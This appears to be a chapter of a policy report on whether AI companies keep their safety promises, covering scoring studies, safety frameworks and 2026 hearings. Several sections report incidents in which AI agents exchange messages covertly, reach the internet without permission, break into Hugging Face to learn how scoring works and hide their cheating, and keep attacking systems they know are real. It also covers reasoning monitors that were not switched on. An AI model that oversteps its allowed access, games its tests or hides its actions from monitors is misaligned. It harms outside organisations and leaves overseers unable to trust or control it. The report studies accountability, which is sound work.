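A hypothetical company, Larkfield, promises to publish a document covering all its test results when it releases a model, and it releases the model on March 3. If it publishes the full document that day, it has kept its promise, but if it publishes on May 10, it is late. If the document omits the biology results, Larkfield has kept only part of its promise, unless it said in advance that it would withhold results that could help an attacker. If Larkfield had instead promised to share the results only with the government, the public would see no document whether or not the company kept its word.

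Company documents mix claims that outsiders can check with claims they can't. In July 2026, OpenAI published a system card describing the tests and safeguards for its GPT-5.6 models. The company rated all three models as High capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, but below High in AI self-improvement. Anyone can confirm that it published these ratings. OpenAI also wrote that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the associated risks". Outsiders can't test that claim without knowing how much remaining risk OpenAI considers acceptable.

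### Scores on the White House and Seoul commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as safety testing, security and public reporting. Nine more companies signed later, and xAI is not among the sixteen.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company reports its safety evaluations. They relied only on what each company had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%, and the average was 53%. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights (the files that make up a trained model), with eleven scoring zero.

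Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they found no adequate public evidence, so a company that scored zero could have broken its promise or kept it without publishing adequate evidence. The companies had promised public reporting under only one of the eight commitments. Wang and colleagues note that a company might object that publishing security details can help thieves, or that it may not be free to reveal what it has shared with a government. They reply that at least one company had published something on each of the security questions, so the others could probably say more. In 2024, MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories how they had met the commitments, and six answered.

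Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 75.6% of the answers. If each answered yes about 53% of the time, the rate in the final scores, kappa would be about 0.51, which is only moderate agreement. OpenAI beat Anthropic by one question out of 30, so their order means little.

The scoring was generous in other ways. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, although half of the sixteen don't make models that produce either. Companies also got credit for a promised step even when they did something else that worked against it. Meta earned its point for protecting children through partnerships with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. OpenAI's 83% is therefore a measure of how many promised steps it documented. (Executives' testimony to Congress earned nothing under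 "information sharing with government", because Wang and colleagues counted only information that wasn't already public.)

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. They also agreed to publish safety frameworks, but eight of the twenty signatories had not done so by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

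*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so better frameworks are already possible. Stelling and colleagues accept, however, that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

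Anthropic could score 80% on the White House commitments and 34% on its framework because the two studies used different standards. Wang and colleagues looked for evidence that a company had taken the steps it promised. Stelling and colleagues compared a company's promises with good practice in older industries, so their scores can't show whether it kept them.

Many of the companies' safety promises are too vague to check. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and it was often unclear who would decide. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) describes one remedy, which is to turn each promise into specific controls that a reviewer can inspect. The wording now also matters legally, because California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, though Stelling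 and colleagues note that nobody yet knows exactly what counts as a violation.

### The AI Safety Index

The most recent scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence up to June 3, 2026, on 37 indicators for nine companies. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator.

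| Company | White House commitments, end of 2024 | AI Safety Index, overall (A+ = 4.3) | AI Safety Index, safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | C (2.28) | C+ |
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ (2.66) | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 77% (as Google) | C (2.01) | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | Not graded | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | D+ (1.32) | C- |
| xAI | Did not sign | F (0.65) | D |

The index has no fixed rule for handling information that companies don't disclose. The institute sends each company a survey to fill gaps in the public record, but it acknowledges that reviewers often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. Reviewers also differed in how they treated missing information. When a company had no reported cases of retaliation against whistleblowers, some found little to evaluate, while others took the absence of complaints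 into account.

A company with a low grade could fairly object to at least two of the 37 indicators, but those two can't explain xAI's F. One is whether the company answered the institute's survey, which xAI didn't do this time. The other is whether it has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company can reject that policy and still test its models carefully. Reviewers also found that nothing in xAI's framework tied the thresholds to decisions about release.

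The institute also concludes that reassuring messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverge from their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. This is close to a finding of inconsistency, but it is the overall impression of a panel that knew which company it was judging. A study that coded pairs of statements would provide stronger evidence.

### How the safety frameworks changed

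Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) highlighted another of the index's findings, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause. The table is based mainly on the reviewers' account. OpenAI announced its monitoring rule later, in August 2026.

| Company | Weakened | Kept | Strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
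| Anthropic | A promise to pause alone became a promise to consider pausing, depending on competitors | A named officer responsible for the policy | Outside reviews of its risk reports |
| OpenAI | It may adjust its requirements in light of what competitors do | A safety advisory group, which leadership can overrule | Compulsory monitoring of capable models in internal training and tests |
| Google DeepMind | Earlier pause commitments no longer have any real effect | Security levels based on work by the research organisation RAND | Coverage of manipulation, misalignment and internal use of models |

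The main reason companies give for adjusting their safety commitments is competition. Anthropic, for example, argues that the overall risk depends on several developers. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause allowing it to adjust its safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risk had changed and would announce any adjustment publicly.

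This argument has some merit, because if a rival has already released a model that helps people build weapons, withholding a similar model prevents less harm. But Anthropic and OpenAI had serious rivals when they made their original promises, so the argument was nearly as strong then. They could say that in 2023 they expected governments or competitors to follow their example, and that this didn't happen. That would be a real change of circumstances, but it would also mean the original promises depended on an assumption the companies hadn't told the public about.

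The change is harder to defend because the Seoul promise contains no exception for what competitors do. A framework that lets a company carry on because its rivals are less careful seems incompatible with that promise, so this is probably a reversal. The companies' best answer is that each sets its own thresholds, and that what counts as intolerable may depend on what is already available to everyone.

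A company's conduct can also be better than its written promise. In August 2026 OpenAI said that, after a serious failure, it had paused some training of its latest models and was still holding back its largest planned run, without waiting for anyone else to do the same.

### What OpenAI said before the Hugging Face incident

When OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it said the model did not cross the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. In tests on two web browsers, the model had found weaknesses but hadn't produced a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI added that benchmarks can't capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. In July, OpenAI published the system card, in which it claimed that the safeguards were sufficient.

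The Hugging Face breach happened the same month, during tests of how well OpenAI's agents could solve cybersecurity problems. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent exchanging messages with others and instances of internet access that the company had not allowed |
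| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security incident after the agents cause an outage, makes repairs and later restarts the tests |
| July 8 | Agents get back onto the internet |
| July 10–13 | Agents find Hugging Face login details and break into its systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that someone has attacked it |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
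| July 19–20 | An alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and it connects them to the attack |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes a full report, and so do two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research |

OpenAI's June and July claims are accurate if read literally. The system card described safeguards for models that customers use, and OpenAI had deliberately left those safeguards off during internal tests to measure what the models could do. Most of the damage came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, although GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. OpenAI later found that its customer-facing setup could make such behaviour more than 100 times rarer. But someone who read the system card might have wrongly assumed that OpenAI had its internal tests under similar control.

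The failure was mostly that OpenAI did not use a safeguard it already had. Its software reads a model's written reasoning and flags dangerous plans. OpenAI used it on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Outsiders had some warning of a gap like this. The Future of Life Institute had noted, from evidence gathered before the attack, that OpenAI finished external testing only after a period of broad internal use.

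### What OpenAI disclosed, and when

OpenAI went public only about a day after linking its agents to the attack. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) called the test environment "highly isolated" and said its security team had discovered the activity internally. It didn't mention that a team had seen warning signs about eight weeks earlier. OpenAI may not have known this yet, since it called the findings preliminary and had only just begun its review. It also promised a technical report "in the coming weeks". The report came out 36 days later and disclosed the missed warning, so OpenAI kept a checkable promise even though the disclosure reflected badly on it.

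Two weeks before OpenAI published its own account of the monitoring, an article about letters from members of Congress cited a Reuters report that monitoring had been off during earlier OpenAI tests (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*).

The outside review by METR and Redwood Research corrected OpenAI's first explanation of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had said in July that the agents were looking for the answers to their test. The review found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked so they could hide their cheating. About 700 agents took part. OpenAI made the review possible by supplying roughly 1,300 agent transcripts, but it asked the two groups to examine only July 7 to 13, so they didn't cover the warning OpenAI's staff missed in May. Forlini also points out that OpenAI left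 out the exact instructions it had given the agents.

None of this shows that OpenAI contradicted itself, since a company can sincerely say its safeguards are good enough and be wrong. Showing inconsistency would require evidence that the people making the claim knew better at the time, or that the company was telling another audience something different. The closest evidence is that the team noticed the agents in late May, weeks before the system card came out. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message exchange or understand its significance. If so, the company failed to pass a warning along. If documents showed that those who approved the system card had read the team's findings, the case for inconsistency would be much stronger.

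The error still counts against OpenAI's readiness, regardless of what its executives sincerely believed. Its agents had been inside another company's systems for days before OpenAI found out.

### What Anthropic found in its own records

On July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests and began searching the records of past ones. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had reached the internet and got into the systems of real organisations. It notified the organisations on July 27 and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on July 30.

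The earliest incidents dated from April, so Anthropic had missed them for about three months. The two organisations it had reached hadn't noticed them either. Anthropic therefore volunteered information that would probably have stayed secret, which is good evidence of candour.

Anthropic also stressed that its case differed from OpenAI's. OpenAI's agents had broken through a barrier, whereas a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing partner had left a connection open. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, so they mistook the real systems for part of the exercise. It considered this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That account explains how the models got out better than it explains why they carried on. In all four runs of one test, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the system it was attacking was real, but this never led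 it to stop. Anthropic reported this too, and said that a newer model had stopped once it realised its target was real.

Anthropic's disclosure partly supports Clark's assurance to Dunn that AI companies publish this kind of research. But the company looked for the problem only after a competitor's disclosure, so Congress can't assume that a company willing to publish problems will find them promptly.

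Anthropic said on July 30 that it was discussing an independent review with METR. About a month later it was still planning one, while OpenAI's outside reviewers had published their findings by August 26.

### Access for outside evaluators

METR and Redwood Research depended on OpenAI for transcripts and conversations with staff, and they became involved only after the damage had occurred. Amodei and Altman promised stronger access in September. ABC News reports that evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops.

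The promised action is fairly clear. Anthropic's commitment took effect immediately, so it can be checked from that date, but Altman gave no deadline. The main weakness is the lack of public evidence, since the public can't see who has been given a badge and a laptop. Outsiders would need to know which organisation has access, when it started, what its staff may not see, and whether they can publish criticism without the company's approval. An evaluator could disclose all of this in its own report.

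Anthropic restated its commitment in the prospectus it published in October, which makes the commitment harder to abandon. OpenAI's promise came into doubt the same month, when it dismissed three safety researchers. One of them reported that the company had objected to the manner of communication with METR. OpenAI disputes that the dismissals were about safety or speaking out. Whatever the reason, evaluators with badges will learn much less if employees are afraid to talk to them. The companies should therefore publish the rules for such conversations, along with the evaluators' names.

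### The September 2026 agreement with President Trump

On September 29, Trump met technology executives including Amodei, Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang at the White House. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that Trump and the executives signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The commitment starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", then sets out specific steps that might "make sense to codify" later. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said the industry's principles included strong internal controls and both internal and external review.

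The opening principle is much closer to Zuckerberg's view that each laboratory should set its own pace than to Amodei's plan for common limits. The two are compatible, since a company can take responsibility for its own models and still want an agreement with its rivals. But a legislator who read only the joint commitment wouldn't learn that several industry leaders had asked for coordinated limits earlier that month.

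When a reporter asked Trump why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people." Senator Brian Schatz doubted that companies heading for the largest share offerings in history would put safety ahead of their value. On the same day, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill that would have made several promises of this kind enforceable. The bill would have required developers to give a new federal board access to each model at least 45 days before release, and to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if the incidents posed an imminent threat to national security. Cruz blocked it, arguing that it gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority.

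Warner's bill met the test for a checkable promise better than most company pledges do, because it specified the act, the deadline and who would receive the evidence. The government has so far made voluntary promises harder to check. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*, report that the White House decided in August not to publish its framework for evaluating the most capable models. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that in October a new government body, the Super Intelligence Force, held its first meeting, commissioned a report on AI risk and assigned an official to set up an incident reporting system. Work on that system was therefore only beginning more than two months after the Hugging Face attack became public.

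Wang and colleagues pointed out that nobody had arranged to monitor the 2023 White House commitments, so two years later the public still couldn't tell what many of the companies had done. They suggested that companies publish a report six months after making such commitments, listing what they had done about each one. For the September agreement, that report would be due at the end of March 2027.

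## Company witnesses and insiders on the same questions

Outsiders couldn't tell how well companies had kept many of their promises to the White House, but some employees could. A researcher may know whether a team finished its tests or ran out of time, and what executives said in unrecorded meetings. Supran and Oreskes had ExxonMobil's internal documents as a source of inside information. For AI companies, the nearest substitute is current and former employees who are willing to talk.

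Evidence from former employees has several weaknesses. Suppose 20 of Larkfield's 2,000 researchers resign in alarm and five of them testify. All five may be truthful, but a committee that hears only them learns almost nothing about what the other 1,980 think. Some critics left after a quarrel and may remember events as worse than they were. Most saw only one part of the company, and what they know goes out of date. Company witnesses are a selected group too, since people who found the danger intolerable have probably left, and those who stay often own shares.

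Confidentiality terms also limit what insiders can say. OpenAI used to ask departing staff to sign a promise not to criticise it and could cancel their shares if they refused. Vox reported this in May 2024, and the company then said it would not enforce the terms. Former staff still had ordinary duties to keep business secrets.

Insiders are most useful when they say what they saw and when, and a document could confirm it. Their forecasts of catastrophe are less useful, but deserve some attention because insiders may have seen unreleased models.

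### The Senate hearing of September 2024

On September 17, 2024, the Judiciary subcommittee that had questioned Altman 16 months earlier took sworn testimony from four people who had worked inside AI companies:

- Helen Toner sat on OpenAI's nonprofit board from 2021 until late 2023, when the board dismissed Altman and he returned within days.
- William Saunders spent three years on OpenAI's alignment team and resigned in February 2024.
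- David Evan Harris worked on election interference and responsible AI at Meta from 2018 to 2023.
- Margaret Mitchell had been a researcher at Microsoft and Google.

Saunders made the most specific accusation. According to the transcript on Tech Policy Press, he said there had been long periods when he or hundreds of other employees could have got past access controls and stolen OpenAI's most advanced models, including GPT-4. OpenAI said publicly that it took security seriously, and in July 2023 it promised the White House it would protect its model weights. Saunders gave no dates, so it isn't clear whether OpenAI had fixed the weaknesses by then. If it hadn't, it probably broke its promise. A question for the record asking which months he meant could have settled this.

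He also said that OpenAI had "repeatedly prioritized speed of deployment over rigor" when testing for dangerous capabilities. Josh Hawley asked Toner whether Altman had been accurate in telling the subcommittee that OpenAI "conducts extensive testing" before releasing any new system and brings in outside experts for detailed reviews and audits. Toner said the company's activities could accurately be described that way, and that the real questions were how much testing was enough and who decided. So a critic who had helped to remove Altman didn't call his statement false, though almost any amount of testing could be called "extensive."

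Hawley's questioning of Toner could have produced a stronger comparison of statements. Toner had said earlier that year that Altman gave OpenAI's board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. When Hawley asked her to elaborate, she said she would do so as far as her confidentiality obligations allowed. She then discussed processes that were already public, so the senators learned nothing new about what Altman had told the board.

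Her examples of weak safeguards came from press reports too. In one, Microsoft released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without approval from a safety board that was meant to coordinate such releases with OpenAI. When The New York Times reported this in June 2024, Microsoft first denied it, then confirmed it. This example doesn't contradict Altman's statement either, because he was talking about releases by OpenAI. But a senator who relied on his statement would probably have assumed that nobody could release an OpenAI model without a safety review.

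Toner's argument about immature science was more damaging to the companies than her examples. The companies often said it was too early to regulate AI because the science of making it safe was so young. Toner restated this as an admission that they had no good way to tell whether their systems would cause massive harm, followed by a promise that they were being "extra, extra safe". Anthropic and Meta had both used the immaturity argument against SB 1047 that summer. A company can consistently say that the science is too young for fixed rules and that it is doing its best in the meantime, but it contradicts itself if it also says its own safeguards are known to be sufficient.

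Harris testified that the two Meta safety teams he had worked on no longer existed. Blumenthal saw such cuts as contradicting the companies' assurances that they could be trusted. The cuts are only suggestive evidence, since a company can move the same work elsewhere. Harris also said that people at two or more of the biggest technology companies joke that regulators are a bear chasing a group of runners, and a company only has to avoid being the slowest. He didn't name the companies, so nobody could ask them about it.

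Mitchell said less about particular companies. In her experience, internal incentives pushed developers to launch quickly. She had made progress on ethics by turning it into something that could be launched, a standard document describing a model's uses and limits. Her account shows how safety work can be neglected under pressure to launch, even when no one makes a false statement.

The subcommittee heard no company witness that day, so nobody replied on the record. Saunders predicted that OpenAI would say it was improving. The month before, OpenAI had accused him and Daniel Kokotajlo, another former employee, of mischaracterising its position on SB 1047, but that dispute was about policy, not about who could have stolen GPT-4.

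### New York's subpoenas

Two years later, the New York City Council questioned companies and former employees on the same day. Julie Menin, the council's speaker, wrote to the heads of five companies in mid-September 2026. Meta agreed to take part. Stan (2026) reports in *'These firms owe it to the public'* that Google and Anthropic declined by the deadline, and that Menin then authorised subpoenas for every company except Meta. The day before the council was due to serve the subpoenas, OpenAI and Google agreed to appear, and Anthropic agreed late that night. The council subpoenaed SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, now part of SpaceX) on September 28.

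Meta, which warns least about AI, was the first of the four companies to agree to testify. Anthropic agreed last, only two weeks after Amodei had called for more outside scrutiny. It was about a month from publishing its prospectus, so its lawyers had reason to be nervous about unscripted answers under oath. But Anthropic tells legislators it wants transparency, so it should have needed less persuading to answer their questions.

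The hearing on October 5 lasted just over ten hours and had 106 speakers, according to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts*. All four companies had agreed to testify under oath. Chen (2026), in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*, names their witnesses:

- Logan Graham leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team.
- Morgan Dwyer is OpenAI's head of policy development and operations.
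- Alice Friend directs Google's policy on AI and emerging technology.
- Shane Cahill directs Meta's AI policy and legislation.

Three former researchers also testified. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and left Anthropic in September, testified voluntarily. *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June, testified under subpoena. A subpoena can give a willing witness some protection if a former employer complains about a breach of confidence, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the witness was reluctant.

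SpaceXAI didn't come, as Menin's office had expected. Bot Mutiny's *SpaceX Agrees to Testify to NYC Council on AI Safety After Subpoena* (2026) cites CNBC's report that the company agreed to appear after the council said it would ask a judge to enforce the subpoena. The company sent Gabriela Castillo Madrid, a senior manager in government affairs, to the October 16 hearing. Devin Kim, a former employee who alleges that the company fired him for raising safety concerns about Grok, testified at the same hearing.

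Kim said that only three of the company's 200 technical employees worked on AI safety training while he was there. According to BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI*, Castillo Madrid testified that she was unaware of Kim's dismissal and allegations. Her answer may well have been true, and it left the council with no company account to compare with Kim's. The Riverdale Press' *‘Unable to produce answers to basic questions’* (2026) reports that Carmen De La Rosa, who chairs the technology committee, described SpaceXAI as "unable to produce answers to basic questions".

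Kim's figure is that three of 200 staff (1.5%) worked on safety, at a company whose founder has put the chance of AI ending humanity at 10% or 20%. The company should respond to this. Other staff may have done safety work under a different name, which the company could show from its staff records.

### The request for a number

On October 5, Menin asked each company to "quantify the risk posed by AI in the worst case catastrophic scenario". Dwyer replied, "I don't know", and added that it didn't matter whether the chance of catastrophe was 1%, 10% or 20%. "None of these levels is remotely acceptable," Dwyer said (ABC News, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*, 2026). Dwyer also said OpenAI should not train a model unless it could make an extremely strong case that people could keep the model under control.

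BKReader's *AI Could ‘End in Human Extinction’* paraphrases Cahill as saying he didn't have "the precise quantifiable framework" in front of him. Menin called this inability to quantify the risk "troubling at best". Stan (2026) reports in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* that Graham and Friend gave no figure either.

| Speaker | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Dwyer, OpenAI | Worst-case catastrophe | "I don't know" |
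| Cahill, Meta | Worst-case catastrophe | No figure to hand |
| Graham, Anthropic | Worst-case catastrophe | None |
| Friend, Google | Worst-case catastrophe | None |
| Coxon, formerly OpenAI and Anthropic | Humanity loses control of AI | More likely than not |
| Turner, formerly Google DeepMind | AI takes over | About one in three |
| Kokotajlo, formerly OpenAI | AI destroys or catastrophically harms humanity | 70% |
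| Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | Things go catastrophically wrong for civilization | 10–25% |

Kokotajlo gave his figure to The New York Times in 2024, and Amodei gave his on a podcast in 2023. The figures are for different events, so we can't conclude from the table that Kokotajlo is twice as worried as Turner. Coxon thought loss of control was more likely than not and said that it "could end in human extinction", without saying how likely extinction was.

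Anthropic's lack of an answer is the hardest to excuse. No senator had asked Amodei for an overall estimate in 2023, but Menin asked for one, and Amodei had been giving one in public for years. Graham could have cited Amodei's range, called it a guess, and said whether the Frontier Red Team's work supported it. The approaching share offering may explain some caution, and an employee doesn't have to agree with the chief executive. But this omission is clearer than any in Anthropic's testimony to Congress.

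Google's position is easier to reconcile with its leaders' statements. The extinction statement that Demis Hassabis signed gives no probability, and Shane Legg's 2011 range was so wide that it amounted to saying he didn't know. Friend could have told the council the same thing, and members would have benefited from hearing that a founder of Google's laboratory couldn't rule out very high odds.

Zuckerberg has warned so little about catastrophe that Cahill had no well-known estimate of his to leave out. However, Cahill's reply implies that Meta has a framework for quantifying the risk, which the council can ask to see. If Meta can't produce one, the reply gave members a wrong impression of how carefully the company had studied the question.

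Jumaane Williams, New York City's public advocate, asked AI companies which guardrail they would fight hardest and why, according to his office's *NYC PUBLIC ADVOCATE QUESTIONS A.I. INDUSTRY LEADERS ABOUT DANGERS AND SAFEGUARDS* (2026). A researcher could compare a company's answer with its letters on bills, clause by clause.

### Does the percentage matter?

Menin called Dwyer's first answer "flippant at best", which seems harsh. About eight billion people are alive, so a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, and a 20% chance means 1.6 billion. No legislature would knowingly accept either risk from a product. If the only question is whether to tolerate a risk of that size, Dwyer is right that the exact figure makes no difference.

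Legislators have other decisions to make, though. Someone who thinks the chance is 1% might be satisfied with outside audits and a slower release schedule, while someone who thinks it is 20% might want to stop development altogether. They would also disagree about how much economic growth or medical progress to give up for a year's delay. A council weighing ten AI bills needs some idea of which estimate is closer.

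Dwyer's own standard also requires a number or an equivalent. If a 1% chance of catastrophe isn't remotely acceptable, then an "extremely strong case" for a model has to show that its risk is well below 1%, and OpenAI would need to be able to estimate that risk fairly well. This could be consistent with "I don't know" if the uncertainty is about AI from every developer over many years, while the strong case covers one OpenAI model at a time. In that case, the council should ask for the figure OpenAI does have, which is the highest chance of losing control that it would accept for the model it is now training, and for the evidence that the model is below it.

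The standard Dwyer described is also stricter than OpenAI's written policy in one respect. OpenAI's safety framework lets the company adjust some requirements when a rival is less careful, and Dwyer mentioned no such exception. The two don't flatly conflict, because the exception covers safeguards against dangerous capabilities in general and Dwyer was talking about human control. But OpenAI should say whether the exception could ever apply to human control.

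When Menin objected, Dwyer repeated that the percentage didn't matter and said that "the commitment to safety" did, and that OpenAI had that commitment. This reply was weaker than the first, which described a condition that a model could fail to meet, because the council has no way to check a general commitment to safety.

### What the former researchers knew

The company witnesses stressed their focus on safety, while the former researchers described reckless companies. Anthropic's prospectus, which came out three weeks after the hearing, lends some support to two of the researchers' claims.

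Coxon told the council that AI now wrote most of the code at these companies and that "people do not check it that carefully anymore". Anthropic's filing supports the first claim, at least for Anthropic, but doesn't cover the second, which is more worrying. Coxon may have been describing his own team or the whole company. The companies could answer him with figures on how much AI-written code a person reviews before anyone uses it.

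Kokotajlo said, "Our ability to even notice misalignment problems is already quite poor", and expected that ability to get much worse soon. He thought the industry was unusually likely to believe it had solved the problem when it had only applied "duct tape that will fall off later". Anthropic's warning that its ability to measure alignment "may decline" is milder and concerns only one company, but it raises the same concern. Agreement between an outspoken critic and a company's lawyers is better evidence than either statement alone.

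Kokotajlo had left OpenAI in 2024, so he discussed some events as an outside expert. His account of the Hugging Face breach relied mostly on what OpenAI and its reviewers had published. He was right that the company took days to find out about it. He added that the agents had earned "reasonable-looking scores on their alignment evaluations" beforehand, a useful point about how little such scores can guarantee.

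Turner had the most direct knowledge of a particular decision. He testified that he sent Hassabis 25 pages of contract terms and oversight measures before Google signed a deal with the Pentagon that he said came "with no restrictions against killer robots or mass spying". Hassabis passed the pages to two senior policy executives, and by Turner's account Google signed before they had finished evaluating them. Turner knows what he sent, and emails could confirm when, but he is less likely to know what the company's lawyers considered without him. He also isn't a neutral witness, because he had left Google over the deal and told the council that he felt ashamed of working there.

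Turner's account weakens any claim that Google's internal policy review reliably shapes its decisions. It doesn't contradict Hassabis's warnings about catastrophe, which concern a different question. Turner also criticised Hassabis's proposal for an industry-funded oversight body, a natural objection from someone who had seen a review inside Google end that way.

### Employees who stay

People still at a company know its current models and have more to lose by speaking, so their criticism can be more informative than a former colleague's. In November 2025, Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, published an essay titled *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He thought that existing models were fairly well aligned and that the hardest part would come later, when models do work that people can no longer check. Five months earlier, Clark had told a congressman not to worry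 about the blackmail experiment. The two statements are consistent if Clark meant only the current models, but Hubinger's readers got a fuller warning than Congress did.

Anthropic isn't inconsistent just because an employee is more worried than its head of policy, and it acknowledges such concern among its staff in its prospectus. These employees risk someone using their candour against the company, as Senator Moreno did with one researcher's estimate in his letter to Amodei. A company might respond by asking staff to keep their estimates to themselves.

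### The dismissals at OpenAI

On October 9, 2026, four days after Dwyer testified, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026) that the company called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

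The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, the outside group that helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. Korbak said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

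Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a real rule about sensitive information while telling an evaluator something the evaluator ought to know. To judge between the accounts, an outsider would need to see the rule and know what the researchers shared and whether OpenAI had punished other people for similar breaches. METR could help establish what the researchers shared. If METR is entitled to see what staff see, as Altman promised in September, OpenAI should explain what information a researcher would be wrong to share with METR.

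Whoever is right, the dismissals make silence from inside OpenAI less reassuring. If 50 Larkfield employees knew of a serious problem and each independently had a 5% chance of reporting it to an outsider, the chance of at least one report would be about 92%, so silence would be fairly good evidence that no such problem existed. If fear of dismissal cut each person's chance to 0.5%, the chance of a report would drop to about 22%, and silence would be very weak evidence. More of the evidence would then have to come from former employees, whose knowledge is older and whom companies can more easily discount as disgruntled.

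One of the bills before the New York council would pay whistleblowers a share of the fines when an AI company breaks the law. That would offset some of their fear, and they would have little reason to invent a case because they would be paid only if it succeeded. The bill would do less for someone in Saunders's position, who thought his employer was rushing its safety tests, unless a law required the company to do those tests properly.

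## Whether testimony holds companies to account

Most of the AI companies that testified to the New York City Council in October 2026 agreed to do so only after the council had authorised subpoenas. Getting a witness under oath doesn't by itself hold a company to account. Four things have to happen:

- The witness makes a precise claim, and someone records it.
- Someone later compares the claim with other evidence.
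- The witness or the company has to explain any difference.
- A consequence can follow, such as a prosecution, a fine or a stricter law.

Suppose Larkfield's chief executive tells a committee that the company finishes its biology tests before every release. A year later, a committee aide finds a test report dated two months after a release. The committee calls the executive back, and the state fines the company. If each step has a 30% chance of happening once the previous one has, the whole sequence happens less than 1% of the time. Doubling the chance at any one step doubles the overall chance, so reformers should start with whichever step is easiest to improve.

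The first step often fails because the claim is vague, like Altman's assurance that OpenAI "conducts extensive testing", or because nobody records it. *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman came to Washington in June 2026 and told Congress to fund AI testing instead of requiring approval for models. Three months later, OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation. Altman's exact words in June would therefore be useful, but meetings like these rarely produce a transcript. In July he and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, were due to meet Senator Mark Warner, whose spokesperson would not disclose the agenda (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence's top Democrat*).

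Legislators are well placed to take the second and third steps together, because they can question witnesses about their old statements. Blumenthal did this with Altman's 2015 blog post. But when Altman called prior approval "disastrous" in 2025, Cruz turned to the other witnesses without asking about the licensing plan Altman had proposed in 2023.

### What US law punishes

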